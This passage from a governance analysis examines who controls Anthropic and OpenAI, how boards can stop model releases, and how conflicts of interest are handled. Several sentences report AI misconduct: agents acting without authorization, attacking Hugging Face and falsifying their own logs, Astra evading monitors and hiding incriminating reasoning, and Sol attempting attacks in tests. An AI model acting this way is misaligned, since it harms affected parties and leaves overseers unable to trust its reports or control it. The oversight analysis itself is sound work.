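Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' share, so if every other voting share opposed the founders, they would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary Class A shares, the kind the public can buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares. Together they held roughly a tenth of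 the company before the offering. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

Shareholders can sometimes give away shares and keep the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes shares that belong to two charities. Those votes make little difference while the founders have a majority, but they would matter if the founders' share lapsed.

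Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and give them a vote on only a few matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. They appear to include changes to the trust, which would make these employees more important than their limited voting rights suggest.

The largest outside investors have almost no votes. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires it. But several of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers, and the company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that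 having such rights doesn't prove that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The map should still include these rights, in a note beside the table, because a supplier who can withhold money or chips may influence a board without electing any directors.

### How the trust filled its seats

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in investment documents from 2021. It was due to elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic revised the design in the meantime. In the version Morley and colleagues described that year, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It also created a seat for newer investors, so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future".

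Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. After that, trustees were to choose their own successors for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Under the 2023 rules, they had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment.

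By November 2026 only Shah was left from the original group. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. A fifth seat was vacant. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its last holder, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", and Cuéllar may have been throughout his time on the trust, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

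The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, well before the deadline, but has had trouble keeping all four seats filled. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, on April 14, and another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported on October 7 that the trust had still not replaced Kreps. The trust therefore had a working majority for at most seven weeks between February and early October.

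During the vacancy, the trust's three directors were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi owed their seats to shareholders, with Razavi elected by holders of preferred shares. The company's certificate of incorporation gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of his sister and Razavi.

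There is no evidence that this happened, or that anyone kept the seat empty on purpose. It is hard to find a director who understands AI and has no stake in a rival. But only the trustees could fill the seat, and they lost their majority because they were slow to do so.

The outside investors had one board seat until the listing. That seat and the other two that the trust does not fill are now decided by the general vote, which the founders control. In effect, the founders now fill three seats instead of two, and the outside investors fill none.

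### Who can change or override the trust

The 2023 design allowed important changes to the trust by three routes:

- The trustees and the company's stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time.

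Anthropic called the third route a failsafe. The company argued that the trust was an experiment and that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try".

On those terms, the second route closed once the trust could elect four of the seven directors. The founders' share has probably changed how the other two routes work. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can form a simple majority of stockholders by themselves, and no supermajority of that vote is possible without them. Outside investors would now need the founders' support to use a provision that once protected them against the trustees.

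Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's remaining protection depends on how many employees would have to agree. The founders would need to win only one staff ballot if a bare majority of those voting is enough, but a fairly small group of worried employees could block them if nine in ten must agree.

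Outsiders had little chance to examine these rules before the company prepared to list. In October 2026, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, also described the trust as opaque. The public record of who controls a private company's board can have important gaps that only a reviewer with access to the company's papers could fill.

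### If the trust's directors oppose a model release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model in 2027. Dario Amodei wants to release it, and the other two directors elected by the founders agree with him. The trust's four directors think it is too dangerous.

If the trust's seats are all full and its directors vote together, they win by four to three. They can order the executives to hold the model back, and can dismiss the chief executive if he releases it anyway. The founders can't remove any of these four directors.

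But the trust's directors have a majority of only one. If one of their seats is empty, or one of them abstains, the board splits three to three. A tie stops a release if the board must approve it, but not if the executives may go ahead unless the board forbids it. The prospectus does not make clear which arrangement applies, as the legal scholar Kevin Frazier noticed. If the listed company has kept the old rule on ties, the chief executive can settle the matter in his own favor either way.

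The trustees have no direct veto over a model release. Bilanz reported that the trust could block important decisions, but according to Popular AI, Anthropic denies in its prospectus that the trust or its trustees have authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees can advise the company and replace a director who votes for a release they consider reckless, though the model might already be in use by then.

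The trustees would also need to know about the release in time. The certificate in force before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Letting the public pay to use a model over the internet may not count as a transfer. Under the 2023 agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, trustees could request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but they would not know to ask about a dangerous model if they didn't know it existed. The company could also refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

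### If the founders want to amend the trust

Suppose that the founders lose the vote on the model and decide that the trust should elect three directors instead of four.

The founders can't do this with their own share alone. If the trustees consent, the founders can probably supply the stockholders' approval, and public shareholders could not stop them. Without the trustees' consent, the founders need the employees' support.

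Anthropic's employees might well support the founders in a dispute with the trust's directors. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, nearly the whole staff took his side within three days. Anthropic's employees work for managers who answer to the founders, and many own shares that could fall in value if the board blocked a major product. But some of them joined because they were worried about dangerous AI, and they would know more than any outsider about whether the directors were right. A vote held a month after the dispute, with both sides' reasons in writing, might produce a different result from one held in the first week, when people were angry.

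The trust's directors could also make the founders' task harder. Delaware law normally requires a board to approve a change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it, and four of the seven directors could refuse. The founders would then have to use the trust agreement. loops reasoned in October that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in that agreement, because the certificate then in force contained none.

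So the founders lose if they act alone and probably win if enough employees join them. The terms that matter most are the size of the majority required among employees, the length of notice before they vote, and whether the trustees may put their case to them. Without a notice period, the founders could call the vote while employees were still angry.

### If several founders leave

If four of the seven founders left within a year to retire, start other companies or work in government, the founders' share would survive. It lapses only after their jointly owned company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

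Control is now more concentrated, because a majority of three founders is only two people, while a majority of seven is four. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, were among the three who stayed, they could together cast 50.1% of the general vote and elect three directors, even if the third founder objected. It would be sensible to have the share lapse earlier, or to require unanimity once only three founders are left.

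A fifth departure that lasted 90 days would end the founders' share. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote and elect three directors. The trust would keep its four, because its share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

Once the founders' share has gone, public shareholders still can't replace all the directors at one meeting, because the board then divides into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once favored this arrangement as a defense against hostile takeovers, and that most large American companies have since moved to electing every director each year. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove a director on such a board only for cause, such as misconduct.

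According to Lichtenberg, whether a founder has left depends on membership of the founders' company, not employment at Anthropic. A reviewer should check whether a founder who resigns from Anthropic must also give up that membership. If not, three people who had not worked at Anthropic for ten years could still control the general vote. A reviewer would also need to know who, if anyone, could overrule the trust once the founders' share was gone. If the employees' votes count only when combined with the founders', the trustees would become very hard to remove.

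### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic bases its case for the trust on externalities, the good and bad effects that a business has on people who never agreed to them. The general public can't negotiate with a company the way customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large effects on the public, from threats to national security to better medicine, and argues that laws have not caught up. The trust gives a majority of directors a reason to consider the public as well as stockholders, mostly in extreme situations rather than daily business.

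Anthropic phased in the trust's power so the company could correct mistakes while it was small and add checks as its effects on society grew. In its prospectus, quoted by KSL, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The argument from externalities is strong, but it supports the trust better than it supports the founders' share. If directors who answer only to investors may neglect the public, so may directors who answer only to the founders, who also own a great deal of stock and have spent years building the product. The founders' share protects the mission against investors who care only about profit, but not against the founders' own mistakes. If Mowshowitz is right, it also gives the founders half of what they need to override the trust.

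Before the founders' share existed, AI Lab Watch argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter see this override power more favorably, and they prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, as Fortune reported in June 2026.

Both views have merit, but it is harder to decide who should be able to overrule the trustees. In 2023 a supermajority of investors could, and they might have done it for money. Now it seems that the founders and their employees can, even though the trust is supposed to check their decisions. As a remedy, Anthropic could promise an outside body notice of any attempt to override its trust, similar to the 21-day notice clause in OpenAI's agreement with California.

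Other doubts concern the trustees themselves. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees in November 2026 had made their name in AI safety, whereas Christiano, one of the first trustees, had. (He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.) Trustees can hire experts or listen to the company's own researchers, but they may struggle to tell who is right.

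### Who reviewed the design

No outside body with the power to require changes appears to have reviewed Anthropic's design. Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini and John Morley of Yale Law School helped design the trust and "red team" it, meaning that they searched their own work for weaknesses. Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors also took part. These advisers were well qualified and probably improved the trust, but Anthropic was free to reject their suggestions.

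The investors had more leverage because they could refuse to invest, but they were negotiating for themselves. Neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor Delaware's attorney general could require a better board.

The advisers Anthropic credits tested the trust as it stood in 2023, three years before the founders' share existed. An independent reviewer in October 2026 could have tested the trust and the share together. The reviewer might have asked for three changes that would not have reduced the founders' votes: a deadline for filling the trust's seats on the board, a written rule on whether releasing a dangerous model needs board approval, and publication of the exact vote needed to override the trustees.

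## Testing delegations: who may decide, and who can stop them

Anthropic's prospectus leaves unclear who may release a dangerous model. A written delegation of power from the board would settle this. An institution's directors make few of its daily decisions, so a reviewer also has to find out who makes the rest.

### The parts of a delegation

A sound delegation has five parts. Suppose the board of the invented Lund Institute lets its chief executive publish the results of safety tests:

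- The power: the chief executive may publish the results of any test the institute has finished.
- Its limits: a second team must have checked the results, and the report must not help anyone build a weapon.
- Reserved matters: only the full board may publish, delay or cancel a report on a firm in which a director, a donor or Maria Lund has invested.
- The duty to report: the chief executive tells the board every month what the institute has published and what it has held back.
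- Withdrawal: the board can suspend the power by a majority vote, with immediate effect, and the power lapses after two years unless the board renews it.

Under these terms, the chair would have had to ask the other six directors before delaying the report on Lund's investment in response to her worried phone call.

Sentebale, a charity for children and young people in southern Africa, lacked clear terms of this kind. Prince Harry and Prince Seeiso of Lesotho founded it in 2006 and became its patrons. A patron supports a charity publicly but is not a trustee and has no legal duties to it. After the trustees adopted a new American fundraising strategy in 2023, a dispute grew among chair Sophie Chandauka, some of the other trustees, and Prince Harry. Both founders resigned as patrons in March 2025, according to the law firm Withers' summary, *Charity Commission concludes compliance case into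 Sentebale* (2025). Several trustees also resigned.

Sentebale's trustees used a "confusing, convoluted and poorly governed process" to give the chair certain powers and to consider making her an executive chair, according to the Charity Commission's *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale*. The Commission held that this amounted to mismanagement, and told the current trustees to set up clearer processes for delegating authority and to define the patron's role in writing.

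The Charity Commission found no evidence that either the chair or Prince Harry had overreached. This clears them of a serious charge, but it is hard to show that people exceeded their powers when those powers were never written down. A patron's role is especially hard to define, because a founder with no formal power may still have great influence over donors and trustees. Clear delegations might not have prevented the quarrel, which was partly about money and strategy. But a reviewer who asked in 2023 to see the chair's powers in writing could have discovered that they were undocumented, well before the regulator reported in August 2025, by which time both founders had left.

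### Tracing one decision

A reviewer who reads an institution's delegations one by one can miss how they fit together. The reviewer can learn more by tracing one real decision on paper, preferably a recent and important one, to see who could have made it, who had to know about it, and who could have stopped it in time.

The last question is partly arithmetic. A power to stop a decision is useful only if

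*n* + *a* + *m* < *T*

Here *n* is the number of days before the person with the power learns of the decision, *a* is the time they need to understand it, *m* is the time they need to meet and give an order, and *T* is the number of days until the decision can no longer be undone.

Suppose the Lund Institute's chief executive signs a contract that lets an AI company delay any report on its models. The directors can cancel the contract within ten days of its signing. If they hear about it on the first day, and then take three days to get legal advice and four to arrange a meeting, they have two days to spare. If they first read about it in the monthly board papers on day 20, their power under the constitution to cancel it has already expired.

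*T* depends on how a company releases a model. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, though it can't undo what people have already done with it, and it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

Institutions often underestimate *a*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized activity by AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's managers could have stopped the tests at any time, but nobody who understood the danger was in a position to tell them to.

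### Who may release an OpenAI model

Two sets of rules govern an OpenAI release. The first is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without waiting for their recommendation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it.

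The second set concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General confirmed the committee's powers. Under the memorandum, it is a committee of the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

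| Part of the delegation | Preparedness Framework | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
| Limits | Dangerous models need sufficient safeguards | The committee can demand more than the thresholds require |
| Information | The committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports | The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives what its board receives |
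| Reversal | The board can reverse a decision | The committee can halt a release |
| Who can change the rules | The chief executive or a designee, on the advisory group's advice | The nonprofit, which must warn the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority |

The two sets of rules are compatible if the chief executive's decision is provisional until the committee approves it. But the framework dates from April 2025, six months before the memorandum, and doesn't mention an approval right. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

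The difference matters when the committee is slow, divided or badly informed. If a release needs the committee's approval, it cannot go ahead until the committee acts, whereas a committee that can only intervene has to act to stop it. The memorandum requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company to provide the approval right, "consistent with current practice", but does not describe that practice. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish it.

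Another weakness of the framework is that the chief executive can rewrite the limits on their own power, because they make the final decision on changes to the framework as well as on releases. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with Critical cybersecurity abilities until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. In 2025 it had not specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

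OpenAI had a fair reason to leave the standard blank, since nobody in early 2025 could have written good safeguards for a model that did not exist. But it could have given only the committee the power to approve the standard.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide what had been left unspecified. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks. On August 18 it said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

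Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated could approve the release. The Safety Advisory Group had to see reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, and Kolter was entitled to whatever the company's board received about them. Altman, the board and the committee could each have stopped the release. No public official had to approve it. TNW (2026) reported that neither the United States nor the European Union approves models before release, although the European Commission had gained powers in August to evaluate models already on the market.

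Lack of time was probably not the problem. A committee member who relied entirely on the news would have had 16 days' notice that Astra might be Critical, and the members presumably knew earlier.

It is harder to tell what they knew. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Somebody decided to accept this risk, but both of OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout, and neither names that person or mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

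The decision may well have been right. OpenAI had built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But these results don't show who weighed them against the loss of monitoring, or whether anyone objected.

There is no public record of the committee halting a release. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published shortly after the memorandum, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. "Request" is also weaker than the memorandum's wording, which lets the committee "require" safety measures.

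OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The committee may have insisted on this, or the executives may have chosen it. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that the committee is passive, because executives who expect a refusal may delay a model before the committee has to ask. A reviewer with access to the minutes could probably find out quickly which happened.

The committee's usefulness also depends on who its members are and who informs it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the committee shortly after Astra's release. But in August OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated news summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A reviewer should ask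 which of those groups now reports to Kolter.

### Twelve companies' safety frameworks

On paper, OpenAI's board oversight is among the best in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI developers' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

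OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on whether a board committee oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. The researchers concluded that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge or oversight from the board.

The same companies did much better at describing how they decide. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for approving development or release. But seven scored 10% or less for having someone whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

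Anthropic was the only company with a well-defined executive post for this kind of risk, called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision together. The researchers couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or check them, and one person can't easily do both.

Frameworks can also become less clear. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in these decisions. The next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider could no longer tell which group to ask.

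The scores have limits, as the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a commitment is on paper, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's low score for board oversight also excludes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which scored 75% on a separate criterion. OpenAI's 90% is based on the passage that lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them, so the score would be the same if the committee had never met.

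### A stop that someone has used or rehearsed

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that is harder to pass on paper. When an institution explains who can stop a decision, its answer must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
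- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation.

An institution that has never used or tested its stop can still pass if it admits this.

OpenAI would get partial credit. Kolter's name and the date of the memorandum are public, but the name of whoever approved Astra is not. OpenAI has not published how many releases the committee has examined or how many it changed, and Kolter would not discuss whether it had stopped any.

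The test catches powers that would fail in use. A committee may have a clear right to halt a release but no way to reach the engineers on a Sunday night, or the engineers may not know they have to obey it. Even people who hold a power and know how to use it may hesitate. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

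In a simple rehearsal, an outside observer could give the committee's chair an invented but plausible warning on the evening before a release, then time how long it takes until someone with access to the system confirms that the release has been stopped. Nvidia commits to regular drills. OpenAI moved away from safety drills in its 2025 framework, preferring to test its models and safeguards continuously. Such testing can find faults in a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the right person would respond to a warning.

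A committee that often stops releases may be alert, or the company may be sending it unsafe models. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop them. They would have companies record each decision before acting on it, including who objected and what became of the objection. The public would see a summary, while the evidence and the objectors' names would stay confidential. This would largely answer Kolter's concern about confidentiality, since a company could report that a committee had delayed one release in a year without describing the model's weaknesses.

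Naming one person as responsible carries a risk, because people who expect blame tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Surgeons, for example, can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this risk by judging whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than how the decision turned out, though they concede that some risk would remain. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their fifty historical examples illustrate the proposal but do not prove that it would work in an AI company.

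The same test applies when an institution delegates to software. An AI agent may keep following an instruction long after the employee who wrote it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare delegating to an agent with granting a power of attorney, which a person gives in writing to a named individual, within limits, and can revoke. They propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. They would also have a separate system record what the agent did, because agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified their own logs.

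### Responsibilities maps in British banks

Since March 2016, each British bank has had to keep a management responsibilities map, a single document that names its senior managers and sets out what each is responsible for, whom they report to, and which matters the board keeps for itself. A parliamentary commission had reported in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The bank must keep the map current and leave no responsibility unassigned. Regulators approve the senior managers before they start and hold a signed statement of each one's responsibilities.

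If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In April 2018 TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the bank was managing its main IT supplier properly.

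The penalty came five years after the failure and was small compared with the bank's. Assigning responsibilities to named people did not prevent the move to the new system. It gave one manager a personal reason to check that the supplier was ready, and gave regulators someone to question when the supplier was not. A map of responsibilities does not by itself give anyone the authority or time to stop a decision.

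Rosenbacke and colleagues would have AI companies publish a similar map that does cover stops, listing who holds each power to halt training or a release, who can override them, and which body must hear about the override. A company could publish one without waiting for a law, but then no regulator would approve the people named or look for gaps. An independent reviewer could do some of that work by interviewing those people separately and asking each who could stop the next release. If the chief executive names a committee whose members think they can only ask for a delay, the company has a gap to close before it releases another model.

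## Testing conflict controls

The person who can stop a model's release may be reluctant to do so because they own shares in the company, sit on its board, or owe their career to its chief executive. Institutions have rules for such conflicts of interest, and a reviewer has to check whether each rule can deal with the kind of conflict the decision-makers actually have.

### Money, duty and loyalty

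Suppose the Lund Institute's seven directors must decide whether to publish a critical report on an AI company. Three of them have a conflict of interest:

- The treasurer owns $200,000 of the company's shares. This is a financial interest, because the report could cost her money.
- The vice-chair also sits on the board of Maria Lund's family foundation, which has invested in the company. He has a divided duty: he gains nothing himself, but he owes loyalty to two bodies that want different things.
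- The newest director was Lund's student, and Lund recommended her for every job she has held. Her conflict is one of personal loyalty. She has no shares and no second post, and might honestly say that she has no conflict at all.

Institutions mainly use five controls. Disclosure means telling colleagues or the public about the conflict. Recusal means staying out of the discussion and the vote. Divestment means selling the asset that creates the conflict. An institution can also hand the decision to a separate committee whose members don't have the conflict, or bar anyone who has the conflict from holding the office.

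| Control | Financial interest | Divided duty | Personal loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns others, but the interest remains | Adds little if both posts are public | Works only if the person recognizes the tie |
| Recusal | Good for occasional decisions | Good if few colleagues share the duty | Good if somebody raises the tie |
| Divestment | Removes it | Nothing to sell | Nothing to sell |
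| Separate committee | Good if members have no stake | Good if members serve only one body | Weak if the founder picks the members |
| Bar on office | Removes it, but shrinks the pool of candidates | Removes it | Can exclude relatives and recent colleagues, but hardly friends |

The treasurer's conflict is the easiest to resolve, because she can sell her shares. The vice-chair must stay out of the vote or give up one of his seats. A standard disclosure form would miss the newest director's gratitude to Lund, since such forms ask about investments, posts and relatives. A colleague would have to raise it, but her colleagues may also be indebted to Lund.

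Disclosure is the easiest control to adopt, and many institutions use no other. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the guessers knew about the incentive. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough. A boardroom is different because colleagues know each other and can ask questions, but the result is still a reason to check what people do with the disclosures they receive.

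### OpenAI's nine dual directors

The OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls have nearly the same directors. In October 2025 nine people sat on the foundation's board, and all but Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Larry Summers then left. In July 2026 the foundation added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. In September Paul Christiano joined only the foundation's board. The foundation therefore has eleven directors, nine of whom sit on both boards.

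OpenAI has the same people serve on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance", according to its *Our structure*. This argument has some force, since Ben & Jerry's and Unilever had separate boards with separate responsibilities and ended up fighting each other in court. Directors who sit on the company's board also hear about its problems sooner than a distant foundation would.

The foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be using that power on themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if these dual directors were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless". It would still protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard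 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was less worried. Obsolete reported that he thought the directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

How badly the two duties conflict depends on the decision. On safety and security, where the company's directors must consider only the mission, a dual director has the same duty in both roles. The duties differ most over money. If the foundation asks for more of the company's staff and computing power for its charitable work, the same nine people are on both sides of the request. The foundation also plans to pay for technical work on AI safety, and Not For Private Gain points out that the foundation might avoid funding research that could find risks in OpenAI's models.

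A dual director who puts the mission first can also lose the company seat. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If the foundation opposed a removal, the others could reach two-thirds only with Microsoft's votes. The foundation's ability to protect directors will weaken as the company issues more shares.

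Some directors have financial interests as well. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several that Musk's lawsuit revealed. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement with California. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone don't show that OpenAI paid too much, or that any of these people voted on the contracts. A reviewer would check the minutes to see who left the room and ask who negotiated the price before the board saw it.

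### Four promises about conflicts

OpenAI made four promises to the attorneys general that bear directly on these conflicts.

Under the first, a second person would join Kolter within a year in serving only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board, but paragraph 14 of the agreement with the California Attorney General says that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. The word "current" most naturally suggests that someone already on both boards would give up the company seat, and OpenAI itself wrote that a second director would "transition". Instead, it appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline.

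Christiano may be more useful to the foundation than a transferred director would have been. He has spent his career on AI safety, and Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. But a transfer would have ended one director's conflict. OpenAI left every dual director in place and had added two more that July. The share of foundation directors with a divided duty has barely changed, from eight in nine to nine in eleven.

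Paragraph 21 promises dual directors yearly training on their duties to each board, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. An employee of the company therefore helps teach directors when to put the foundation's interests ahead of the company's. Training can clear up confusion about the two roles, but it can do little for a director who understands both and still has to choose between them. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the roles separate.

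Under paragraph 15, most of the company's directors will be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the directors assess one another. Three of them, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work, according to research by two watchdog groups that Obsolete describes. If an outsider ruled out those three as well as Altman, who is an employee, only four of the company's eight directors in October 2025 would have been independent, one short of a majority. With the new appointments, five of nine directors would be independent, as long as neither Vélez's bank nor Vince's does significant business with OpenAI.

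Paragraph 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations that consist entirely of independent directors. These are sensible measures, but the board judges the independence of its own members, and so decides who may sit on the committees that are supposed to police conflicts. It would be better for Kolter and Christiano to decide who is independent and publish their reasons.

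### When most of the board would have to leave the room

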